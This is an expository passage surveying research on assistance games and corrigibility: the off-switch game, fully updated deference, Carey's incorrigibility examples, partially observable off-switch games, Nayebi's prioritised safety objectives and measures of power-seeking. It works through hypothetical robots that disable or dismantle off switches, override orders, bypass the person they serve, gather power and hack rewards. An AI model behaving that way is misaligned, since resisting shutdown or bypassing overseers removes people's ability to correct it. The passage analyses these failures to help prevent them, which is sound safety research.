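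Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that a system uncertain about its objective has an incentive to seek supervision. That holds in this example, but the incentive depends on how confident the robot is, and a robot can be confident and wrong. A robot that is 99% sure of the wrong answer is about to lose 18 points by giving away her winter coat, but it values asking at only 0.18 points.

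Unreliable answers further weaken the robot's incentive to ask. Suppose she answers correctly only 80% of the time. If the robot thinks she is equally likely to want the clothes kept or gone, asking is still worth 3.4 points. If it is already 90% confident that she wants them gone, asking is worth nothing, because neither answer would change what it does. Even if she says she wants to keep them, its confidence falls only to 69%, which is above the 61% it needs to donate them. The question still has an information gain of about 0.10 bits, slightly more than the question about the red-eye flight.

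Two answers could change what the robot does. If she says twice that she wants to keep the clothes, and her mistakes are independent, the probability that she does not want to keep them falls to 0.36 and the robot unpacks the box. Asking once, and again only if she says she wants to keep the clothes, is worthwhile as long as each question lowers the robot's score by less than about 0.40 points. A robot that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first question.

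A robot can use the same calculation to decide when to interrupt somebody. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) describes a system that asks people to choose between two actions while the robot is working. The system uses the expected value of the question to decide which actions to show and when to show them, so that it asks sparingly.

A robot can also use the value of information to choose whom to ask. *Active reward learning from multiple teachers* (Barnett, 2023) found that it is often more informative to ask a comparatively irrational teacher. The likelihood formula for a choice between two options shows how this might happen. Suppose the robot knows which option is better but not whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. A perfect teacher picks the better option in both cases, so her answer doesn't help the robot estimate the gap. A teacher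 with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if the gap is 1 point and 95% of the time if the gap is 3, so the robot can estimate the gap from how often she makes mistakes over several questions.

### Learning first or learning while acting

In the box example, asking is an action the robot weighs against donating and unpacking. Many designers instead split learning from acting. One module learns what the person wants, and another optimises the resulting estimate. Rohin Shah, lead author of the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, compared the two designs in an interview on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. He calls the split design *reward learning* and the combined design *assistance*, because the combined agent acts as the robot in an assistance game.

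In the split design, the learning module can pass on a full probability distribution over reward functions, and the other module then maximises expected reward under it. Because no more evidence arrives after that point, this is equivalent to maximising the posterior mean reward. The system therefore acts as a fixed-reward agent once learning ends, however many questions it asked before then.

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her. All three pies need the same crust, so an assistant makes the crust, asks about the filling when she gets home, and then finishes the pie. The split design can't represent this plan, because the robot does some of the work before asking the question. Suppose the crust takes an hour, the filling and baking take another half hour,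 and Alice gets home in an hour. The assistant's pie is ready 30 minutes after she arrives. A robot that has to learn first can wait for her and serve the pie 90 minutes after she arrives, or it can guess now and be right about a third of the time.

The crust is worth making early because it is useful whichever pie she wants. Electricity and money are also useful for most purposes, so this kind of planning might give an uncertain agent *more* reason to gather them.

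An assistant is also better at judging which questions to skip. In Shah's example, a household robot that is only trying to learn the reward function asks Alice when she likes to have dinner, then what colour she would paint the house, and eventually where she would hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these bear on her true reward, and the learning module can't rule out an alien visit because the other module makes the predictions. An assistant can put the question off until aliens look likely. A designer can get part of this benefit in a split system by giving the learning module access to candidate plans, as Lindner and colleagues did for the robot collecting food.

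The remaining advantage Shah describes is that an assistant can learn from what Alice does and help her with the same task. If she starts getting out the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A split system could watch her bake one whole pie and then help with the next. *AssistanceZero* (2025) makes a related criticism of autocomplete assistants such as Copilot, which try to predict or replace a user's actions instead of complementing them.

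People often suggested to Shah that a split system could alternate between ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting. He doesn't think this works, because the modules still don't communicate. Whenever the acting module runs, it plans as though the current estimate were final, so if apple is slightly ahead, it plans an apple pie. A learning phase might happen to fall between the crust and the filling, in time to change the filling, but the acting module can't rely on that and wouldn't wait for it.

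The distinction between assistance and reward learning concerns how a system reasons once it is running, which Shah stresses is separate from how developers trained it. Human feedback could in principle train either kind of system. A language model that stops halfway through a task to ask a clarifying question is at least behaving like an assistant. Shah also says that assistance and reward learning are equivalent if the assistant must finish all communication before it starts acting. The advantages of assistance come entirely from being able to mix communication and action.

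Learning the reward while acting takes a lot of computation. Shah explains that we can turn an assistance game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, which is an MDP where the agent can't see part of the state. The hidden part is the true reward, and the person's behaviour becomes part of how the world responds to the agent. To solve a POMDP exactly, the agent has to keep a probability for every possible hidden state and plan for everything it might observe. With 20 questions and five possible answers to each, it might receive any of about 95 trillion sequences of answers. Shah's argument is about what an optimal agent would do, and he acknowledges that his paper left open how to build one.

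*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, presented by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues at a 2026 conference, studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. The person knows something about the world that the assistant can't see, and the assistant observes only the person's actions. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting. It measures success by *assistance regret*, the gap between the pair's total reward and what they would have earned with the best pair of policies in hindsight.

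### Planning for the worst case

A robot that can't ask anyone can still be careful if its planning rule penalises risk. Under the simplest such rule, the robot finds the lowest reward that any candidate gives each action, then picks the action whose lowest reward is highest. Donating the box or unpacking it could lose 8 points, so the robot cleans around it. It does this at even odds and also when it is 90% sure that its owner wants the clothes gone. In the second case, it gives up 5.2 points on average.

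This rule can make the robot more willing to ask. If she answers reliably, asking guarantees 10 points, so the worst-case robot will give up any amount below 7 points for an answer, however confident it is. At 90% confidence, a robot that maximises expected reward would give up at most 1.8 points.

The rule works less well, though, if her answers are unreliable. Suppose again that she is right 80% of the time. A robot that commits in advance to doing what she says can expect 6.4 points whichever candidate is right, so asking seems worthwhile. But both candidates are still possible after she answers. If the robot then works out the worst case again, donating could still lose 8 points, so it goes back to cleaning around the box. No number of unreliable answers will change this, so a robot that foresees it has no reason to ask.

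In practice, planners usually avoid the problem by taking the worst case over a sample from the posterior, which tends to leave out unlikely candidates. A larger sample makes the robot more cautious. If the robot is 90% confident in one candidate, a sample of 10 contains only that candidate about 35% of the time, in which case the robot donates the box. With a sample of 100, that almost never happens.

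Shah also mentions planning for the fifth-percentile reward. A robot that did this would donate the box once it was more than 95% sure, and would then ignore the remaining risk even if being wrong meant losing 8,000 points.

A designer can also penalize variance by scoring each action as its average reward minus a coefficient times the variance of its reward across the candidates. At 90% confidence, donating has a variance of about 29, so with a coefficient of 1 it scores 8.2 − 29.2, or −21, and the robot cleans around the box. It would have to be about 98% sure before it donated anything. Unlike worst-case planning, this rule can reject an action that is better than the chosen one under every candidate. For example, another action might give a reward of 4 if she wants the clothes gone and 20 if she wants to keep them, which is better than cleaning around the box in both cases. At even odds,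 it has an average of 12 and a variance of 64, so it scores −52 and the robot rejects it.

Worst-case planning depends on where each reward function's zero is set. If we add 20 points to every action under the candidate reward function in which she wants the clothes gone, her preferences don't change, because the actions' order and the differences between their rewards stay the same. A robot that maximises expected reward makes the same choice as before. But the lowest reward for unpacking is now 10, so the worst-case robot unpacks the box.

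Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this when they were designing the planner for Lavaland. Rewards are relative, so a cautious robot needs something to compare them with, and they tried three reference points:

- If the starting state counts as zero under every candidate, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- If the average features from the training environment count as zero, it looks for a route similar to the ones it would have taken in training.
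- They also compared each route with the other routes available on the map, which roughly controls for how much reward the map offers.

The training average worked best. The paper attributes this to the test maps being similar to the training map apart from the lava, and says the right choice probably depends on the situation.

They also compared taking the worst case once for a whole route with taking it separately at each step. Suppose the robot's sample contains one candidate reward function that takes off 10 points for lava and another that takes off 10 for moss. If a route crosses one cell of each, the worst case is −10 for the whole route but −20 when taken step by step. The stepwise rule is more pessimistic than any candidate in the sample, but it was substantially more robust in their tests. They suspected this was because they could only draw a limited sample. Stepwise planning works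 if each dangerous terrain has at least one candidate that penalises it, whereas planning over whole routes needs a single candidate that penalises them all.

### An experiment with batches of environments

The Lavaland robot was cautious and the flight-booking agent asked questions, but neither did both. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a single-author preprint that builds on Mindermann and colleagues' code, combines the two. Tung and colleagues simulated new environments to cover features missing from the training environment, while Liampas uses those the agent meets after deployment.

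The agent stores these environments until it has a batch of, say, five. It then picks a query, a set of five candidate rewards, that it expects to be most informative across the batch. The designer answers each query separately for each environment, and the agent carries its updated posterior over to the next batch. Liampas also tried asking for one answer per batch, based on total reward across the environments, but the posterior never settled on a reward function. A candidate can be the best of the five in one environment and the worst in another.

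The test environment was a 12×12 grid with walls, goals, and a set of features in each cell. As in the 2018 experiments, a program that knew the true reward answered the questions. With the same way of choosing queries, the older single-environment method came close to optimal after about 50 queries but never fully identified the true reward. The batch method did identify it:

| Set-up | Queries | Answers |
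|---|---|---|
| Single environment (older method) | about 50 | about 50 |
| Batches of 5 environments, 5 queries per batch | 6 | 30 |
| Batches of 5 environments, 1 query per batch | 3 | 15 |
| Batches of 10 environments, 3 queries per batch | 1 | 10 |

Liampas reports progress by the number of Bayesian updates, one for each answer. The designer has to answer each of the 6 queries five times, so the fair comparison is 30 answers with 50, or 10 with 50 in the best case, rather than 6 with 50. That is still a clear improvement, and it makes sense that the same question teaches the agent more in a new environment than in one it has already asked about. In the run that took six queries, the sixth was the first that the agent asked about its second batch.

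Liampas then compared a planner that maximises expected reward with four cautious ones. Two subtracted the variance, with a coefficient of 1 or 100, and the other two took the worst case at each step over 10 or 100 sampled reward functions. A variance coefficient of 1 gave the best balance between reward and certainty.

In another run, each new batch introduced features absent from all earlier ones. The agent needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance. While it was very unsure, the cautious planner's variance was almost half the ordinary planner's. Forty updates in this run is eight queries, or four of the six batches, so the agent seems to have been doing well before it saw the last features. It isn't clear why, but perhaps those features rarely affected which route was best.

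Until the agent had nearly worked out the true reward, the cautious planner earned much less true reward than the ordinary one and tended to stay near its starting point. The gap closed abruptly at about the time the ordinary planner became optimal, which is also when caution stopped mattering. Liampas calls the problem *blindness to success* and describes a worse version, in which a high enough penalty for variance may lead the agent to choose an action it is sure is harmful over a good one it is unsure about.

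The halved variance shows that the agent preferred outcomes it was surer about. It isn't direct evidence of safety either, because Liampas measured it by scoring the agent's routes with reward functions drawn from the agent's own posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often their robot drove into lava, which is a better test. A cautious planner would be worth its drawbacks in a world with rare disasters, but these results don't show how many disasters it would prevent. The preprint mentions the pursuit of power as something a well-designed reward should avoid, but its experiments didn't test for it.

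### Hedging and discounting

An agent can also choose its questions according to risk. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a robot that asks for help in the parts of its environment where its policy could be badly wrong. In a gridworld, simulated driving, and a table-setting task, this method did better than standard ways of choosing questions.

Daniel Brown of the University of Utah treats caution and asking questions as complementary. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025), the abstract for a talk, describes an algorithm that optimises behaviour over several reward functions inferred from human input, even if they conflict. It hedges between them instead of trying to work out which is right. The agent asks for more input when it is too unsure to decide how to act. Brown also reports that, for robots that learn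 from images, his method infers a distribution over rewards in a few minutes, while earlier methods would have taken days.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), the agent gives less weight to a reward if it has reason to doubt it. It doesn't ask questions while it acts. Instead, it trains several neural networks to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and checks how far they disagree. It also checks how far human annotators disagree about the reward itself. Singha compares the method with nine others across the study and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in gridworlds. When Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the annotations, safety violations stayed near zero with this method but rose almost in proportion to the noise with the others.

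However, the three annotators were simulated. The method also assumes that the reward is most likely to be wrong where the networks or the annotators disagree. This is reasonable for unfamiliar situations and ambiguous tasks, but not for the simulated claw that only seemed to grasp the ball, because it would have fooled every annotator. If all the annotators agree and the networks have had plenty of data, the agent doesn't discount the reward, even if it is wrong.

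## When will the agent let people correct it or switch it off?

An agent that is confident and wrong does much less damage if somebody can stop it in time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls a system *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. The robot that parks under the sofa is not corrigible, because it works against its owner when she wants to shut it down. Russell's claim that a robot unsure of its reward will let people switch it off is based on a simple game.

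### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the person it works for. She knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but it wants U to be high because it is trying to maximise her reward. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act straight away, by disabling the switch or bypassing her in some other way. This earns U.
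- It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which earns U, or switches it off, which earns 0.

Suppose she is rational, so she lets the robot go ahead when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then earns U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

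$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The left side is what the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is the best it can expect from deciding alone. Waiting is therefore never worse. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative, and the size of the advantage is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

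The robot gains when she stops a harmful action it would otherwise have taken, or allows a good one it would otherwise have forgone by switching itself off. This gain is the value of information again, because the robot learns whether the action is good from her decision to switch it off or let it act.

The argument depends on the robot's owner having a reason for what she does. If lightning operated the switch, the expected value of waiting would be some fraction of the average U, and the robot could always do at least as well by acting or switching itself off. The same is true if the robot models her as a random part of its surroundings. So a robot that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to wait only if it also treats her behaviour as evidence about the reward.

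### When the person makes mistakes

Say the cleaning robot is about to throw out a stack of old newspapers. This is worth +10 to its owner if she wants them gone, which the robot believes with probability p, and −10 if she was keeping them. She makes the wrong decision with probability ε either way. The robot can expect

$$\text{acting: } 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

$$\text{waiting: } 10p(1-\varepsilon) - 10(1-p)\varepsilon = 10(p - \varepsilon)$$

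Waiting beats acting exactly when ε is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the chance that the robot is wrong if it acts alone, it defers only while she errs less often than it expects to err itself. (If p is below one half, the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and it waits when ε is below p.)

| | Act | Wait, ε = 0 | Wait, ε = 0.1 | Wait, ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3.5 |
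| p = 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6 |

At p = 0.7, the robot waits for anyone who errs less than 30% of the time. At p = 0.95, the limit is 5%, so the robot no longer waits for an owner who errs 10% of the time, even though it is still uncertain about its reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and sometimes it is what we want. They give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler as its only passenger, which shouldn't offer the child a way to switch it off on the road to preschool. A robot that is *certain* of U gains nothing from anybody's judgement, so waiting for a person's decision is optimal only if that person never makes a mistake.

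The newspapers are a fairly demanding case because the stakes are equal. If throwing them out could lose 1,000 points instead of 10, with ε still at 0.1, the robot would keep waiting until it was about 99.9% sure. People may also be more careful when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, using the same kind of noisy choice as in the flight example. With β = 0.5 per point, she errs less than 1% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 38% of the time when 1 point is. The robot would then wait for her on important decisions and act without her on trivial ones, which seems about right. But this depends on her seeing that a decision is important, and a person may not recognise the harm in a plan she doesn't understand.

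In the paper's simulations, a designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it more unsure of the person's preferences, but past a certain point this made the robot less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from, because a robot that knows little about her preferences can't pick a good plan to show her.

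### Fully updated deference

As the agent learns about its goal from people, it has less reason to defer to them. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the *problem of fully updated deference*.

The robot can stop deferring to its owner after a single answer. Suppose it starts at p = 0.7, its owner errs 10% of the time, and when it asks about the newspapers, she says to throw them out. By Bayes' rule, p rises to 0.95, which is past the point where the robot would wait for her. As it carries the stack to the bin, she reaches for the switch. If the robot treats her two decisions as independent evidence about the same fixed preference, they cancel out and p falls back to 0.7. Acting is then worth 4 points and stopping is worth 0, so the robot keeps her from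 the switch if it can. She would have to reach for it twice before the robot agreed to stop, whereas one reach would have been enough when it first asked.

Yudkowsky's objection also applies before the agent has learned anything. An agent that expects to learn its goal by watching people may prefer to watch them and then act, rather than let them switch it off now. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, her decision about the switch is the only source of information about U. They acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. For example, if the robot at p = 0.7 could learn U for certain from her diary, doing so with the switch disabled would be worth 7 points, compared with 6 for waiting.

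One reply is that an agent that has really learned what she wants *should* ignore her mistakes, just as the car should ignore the toddler. This is correct if the agent's confidence is justified, but the switch is mainly there in case it isn't. A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* gives a better reply. Even an agent that knows her preferences exactly may lack some fact that she has, such as that the newspapers belong to a neighbour. Uncertainty about facts can therefore keep the agent waiting even when it is no longer uncertain about the reward. This works only if the agent allows for facts it doesn't know, and if she knows things that it doesn't. The second condition gets harder to meet as agents become more capable.

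### Obedience against performance

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how deference fades over many rounds. In each round, a person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot obeys or does something else. It learns her reward from all her orders, including the ones it disobeys. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows an order, and the *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that always obeys.

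The robot can have a positive autonomy advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. With a correct model, the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. If she is, each order is the best action under every candidate reward that fits her orders so far, so the robot can't improve on it. If she makes mistakes, the robot can average over her past orders to infer what she wants, then correct the orders that don't fit.

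In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's advantage grew over time and its obedience fell, until it obeyed only the orders that were best for the person giving them. A less rational person eventually gained more from a disobedient robot, although the robot took longer to learn from her.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong list of the features the person cared about. When the list left some out, the robot overrode orders based on them because it took those orders for mistakes. It obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

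In the extreme case, no candidate reward could justify the person's order. In the paper's example, a robot scores actions by a weighted sum of two features and can choose among three actions, whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights are, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one, so the robot never has a reason to choose the middle one, even if the person orders it. This should worry anyone who wants an off switch, because the natural way to describe "do nothing" is with a zero for every feature.

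Milli and colleagues propose two safeguards. First, the robot can act on the single reward function that makes a person's orders most likely, instead of on its posterior mean. Such a robot follows her first order if any candidate reward function could justify it, and it makes the same choices even if it is wrong about how reliable she is. A robot that uses the posterior mean has neither property. Second, the robot can begin by obeying ten orders. For each one, it checks whether its model would have led it to obey if it had seen only that order. The model should nearly always do so. If it doesn't, the robot concludes that its list of features is incomplete and keeps obeying. In simulation, this second safeguard protected the robot when features were missing and did little harm otherwise.

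Both safeguards, by design, make the robot depart from what is optimal under its own model, because uncertainty about the reward isn't enough to ensure that it accepts correction or shutdown when that model may be wrong.

### When the agent's model is wrong

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines the effect of a single programming mistake. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one, which is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. A person knows which value is correct, and the robot is supposed to learn it from her. But one time in ten, the robot's code contains a sign error that makes it believe the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The robot doesn't know that its code might contain an error.

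A robot with this error is still uncertain about its reward and still updates on what she says. But both values it considers possible are higher than 1, so nothing she says can make it choose the safe action. In 5% of cases, the code is faulty and the true value is −50. Those cases lower her average result by 2.5 points, and she can gain at most 1.9 from the rest. The faulty robot would also ignore an off switch, because it is sure that U is positive and can only interpret her order to shut down as a mistake.

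Carey then tries the obvious repairs:

1. The designer can hard-code the robot to shut down on command. This works as long as the robot can't avoid the situations where the switch works, and her average result rises to 0.9. If the robot can avoid them, it does, because it expects her to give the order by mistake occasionally.
2. The designer can give the robot a large reward for shutting down. The faulty robot then shuts down on command, but a robot with correct code also shuts down when nobody wants it to.
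3. The designer can pay the robot exactly what it would expect to earn by carrying on, an idea called *utility indifference*. The robot then has no preference either way, so a trivial benefit can tip it. If it can reuse the button's parts for something else, it dismantles the button.

The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* still holds, because it assumes the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey argues that real systems won't meet this condition. Exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible world and reward is intractable, so designers have to use approximations, which may contain bugs. And people most need an off switch when something that the designers didn't foresee has gone wrong.

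A careful designer could make Carey's faulty robot less sure of itself by reserving some probability for "my reward formula is wrong", but this doesn't help much if that probability is small. A robot that reserves one chance in a thousand for being wrong about the newspapers would wait only for an owner who errs less than one time in a thousand. The designer would also have to work out how the owner would behave if the formula were wrong, or the robot couldn't learn from her behaviour.

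Carey also gives an example where the initial period of obedience fails. Suppose the robot's software can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as "a". Whenever the human chooses the good one, the robot correctly predicts "a", so it passes the check. It then starts acting for itself and performs the bad one, so if the good action was shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

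Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on as little of the system as possible. He suggests a small module that can override everything else and is simple enough to verify, and an agent that has no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such an agent is feasible within an assistance game but doesn't construct one.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

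In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the person rational and the agent's model correct, but each side sees only part of the situation.

Their main example is an assistant that helps somebody delete files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that was written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

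| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, she has to decide from her version number alone. She stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and lets it run on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. Always waiting is worth 1 on average.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, she can infer that the code is modern, so she stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average rises to 7/4, and this is the only optimal plan. The assistant shares her goals and she is perfectly rational, yet it bypasses her half the time because its choice of when to wait gives her information.

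If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would block both bad combinations and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can communicate everything it has seen can always defer without loss. The same holds if the person already knows everything the agent knows. But if the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Yudkowsky's objection is similar, but it is about preferences instead of facts.

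Giving the person some of the information she lacks can improve the outcome but make the assistant less deferential. In a variant of the example, her system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. One type of code suits 1.0 and 2.0, and the other suits 1.1 and 2.0. When she can see only the first digit, the assistant's best plan is always to wait, for an average payoff of 1. When she can see the full version number, the average under the best plan rises to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking. If it still always waited, the average would be only 7/6. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the agent less information makes it wait less, and others in which adding one message that it could send the person changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

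In all of these cases the agent bypasses her for her own benefit. But Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in the model may leave out part of what she wants, and an agent that avoids shutdown to maximise it would then be a concern. They don't know how often games like these come up in practice. Still, the condition that makes deference safe seems unrealistic for capable systems, because an agent that has read a million lines of code can't pass all of it on to a person in a form she can use.

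Their game also lasts a single round and puts no penalty on waiting. They cite Freedman and Gleave (2022), who show that the original result holds only if feedback carries no penalty. As with any question, the robot waits only if the answer is worth the delay, and at p = 0.95 even a perfectly rational owner's decision about the newspapers is worth only half a point.

### Noisy people and forced choices

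In the newspaper example, we gave the robot its probabilities. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns them. The person first reveals some of her preferences by choosing between pairs of options, and the robot fits a statistical model to her choices. It then proposes a new option and decides whether to implement it, drop it, or leave the decision to her.

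The earlier *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also recast the problem in formal game theory, but it modelled an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. Benavoli and colleagues consider this unrealistic and model the person as *boundedly rational*. In one version of their model, she has trouble telling similar options apart, so noise sometimes affects which one she chooses.

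The robot always stays under a person's supervision if she is fully rational, but if she is boundedly rational, it does so only if it models its own uncertainty about what she wants. A robot might instead treat a single best estimate as exact. Say it estimates that its proposal is better than the status quo by 1 unit, and her judgment of each option has noise with a standard deviation of 1. She would accept the proposal 76% of the time, so the robot calculates that asking her would lose about a quarter of the gain, and it goes ahead without asking. It would do the same if the estimated gain were 0.1, although a small error in the estimate could easily mean that the proposal is worse than the status quo.

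This condition is necessary but not sufficient. The robot that gives the newspapers a 95% chance of being rubbish models its uncertainty but still doesn't wait for an owner who errs one time in ten. The proof also assumes that the robot knows how noisy her decisions are and starts with the right prior, which is the assumption that Carey rejected. Most existing systems don't meet even the necessary condition. Standard neural networks make single-value predictions, and reward models for language models usually give each answer one score.

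Benavoli and colleagues also criticise how developers collect preferences. An annotator comparing two answers usually has to pick one, even if she finds them incomparable, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate. If she sees the same pair again, she may pick the other. The robot treats the reversal as a sign that she is unreliable, and the less reliable she seems, the less reason it has to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look boundedly rational to the robot. They propose letting her decline to choose and letting the robot represent incomplete preferences.

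For shutdown, they supplement uncertainty by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading it. This makes the utilities *non-Archimedean*, meaning that one value is infinitely larger than another. They build on a result by Elliott Thornley, who showed that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether somebody presses its shutdown button, and will then try to cause or prevent the press. They acknowledge that it would be hard for an agent to learn this priority from preference data, so a designer would probably have to build it in.

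### Correcting the robot in one move

A person who can't reach the switch may still be able to correct a robot through her own part of the task. In the block-building example by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, there are two possible shapes, A and B. When she has to move, a block at the side fits either shape, and a block on top fits only B. She can't correct the robot this way once it gives the wrong shape a probability above two thirds.

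If she wants A, she puts her block at the side. A robot that thinks she is working alone reasons that somebody building A would always make this move and somebody building B would make it half the time. If it gave A a probability b beforehand, the probability becomes

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With b = 0.25, this is 0.4, so the robot still builds B. Making her more rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person building B alone would also be indifferent between the two moves.

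In the solution, published in July 2026, the robot simulates a person who is thinking about how such a robot will respond. Somebody who wants B would then put the block on top, because this leaves no doubt, and somebody who wants A would put it at the side. Each move now identifies one shape, so the robot learns her goal in a single step, whatever it believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this short calculation optimally solves the whole game for a class of problems they call *action-separable* assistance games, without the large amount of planning usually needed.

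This works only if her goal is on the robot's list and different goals lead her to different moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method on a simple block-building task, which is much tidier than most work people would want help with. They argue that a robot of this kind responds more to people's cues even if its model of them is inaccurate. That may be true, but a person who wants B and puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot would mislead it completely.

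### Deference without uncertainty

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives up on deriving deference from uncertainty. His agent has five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid large or irreversible side effects.
5. Do the task.

The weights on these objectives are far enough apart that success at the task can never compensate for failing to wait. In the newspaper example with p = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, acting is worth half a point more than waiting, so a reward-uncertain robot acts, while Nayebi's agent waits. Even if Nayebi's agent treated all five objectives as settled, which would make it a fixed-reward agent, it would still defer more reliably than the reward-uncertain robot.

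Nayebi proves that the agent always waits in his version of the partially observable off-switch game, regardless of what each side knows or how unreliable the person is. Carey's sign error would also do less harm here. The agent would still wait if the error were in the task objective, although it would never wait if the error were in the first objective. The designer has to get a few simple rules right instead of a complete account of human preferences, which is close to what Carey asked for.

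The drawback is that the agent also waits for the toddler. Nayebi shows that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent, so an agent can defer perfectly and still do harm if the person approves the wrong things. His guarantee that the person does no worse than zero on average assumes that she is *vigilant*, meaning that she switches the agent off whenever shutdown looks better given what she has seen and heard. It also assumes that switching the agent off is not harmful on average. The third objective may help her less than it seems to, because it requires only that every statement the agent makes is true, and an agent that tells her nothing meets that requirement.

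A developer would probably have to train some of these objectives instead of writing them down exactly. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. He measures the error in the objectives as the largest gap between the learned and intended values across all possible courses of events. Developers normally measure average error on a sample of test cases, and a low average doesn't rule out a large error in a rare situation, such as the first time somebody tries to switch the agent off.

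## Does uncertainty about the reward make an agent seek less power?

Mathematical results mostly count against the claim that uncertainty about the reward makes an agent seek less power. An agent that expects to learn its reward later often has more reason to gather options than one that already knows it. Such an agent can still defer to people, because deference is about how it responds to them, and power-seeking is about which situations it tries to reach. For example, a robot could always wait when its owner reaches for the off switch and still spend the rest of the day collecting keys, batteries and money.

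### A number for power

To put a number on an agent's power, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take a probability distribution D over reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent could do from a given state under each one, and average the results:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

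Here V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect from state s if R were its reward function. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so POWER stays finite however patient the agent is.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off for good stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. With three states, its POWER is 3/4. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER.

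A state's POWER also depends on D. If the only reward function in D rewards the robot for being off, then the off state has the highest POWER. POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. As Turner and colleagues point out, some policy has you pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

### Why most fixed rewards favour the hub

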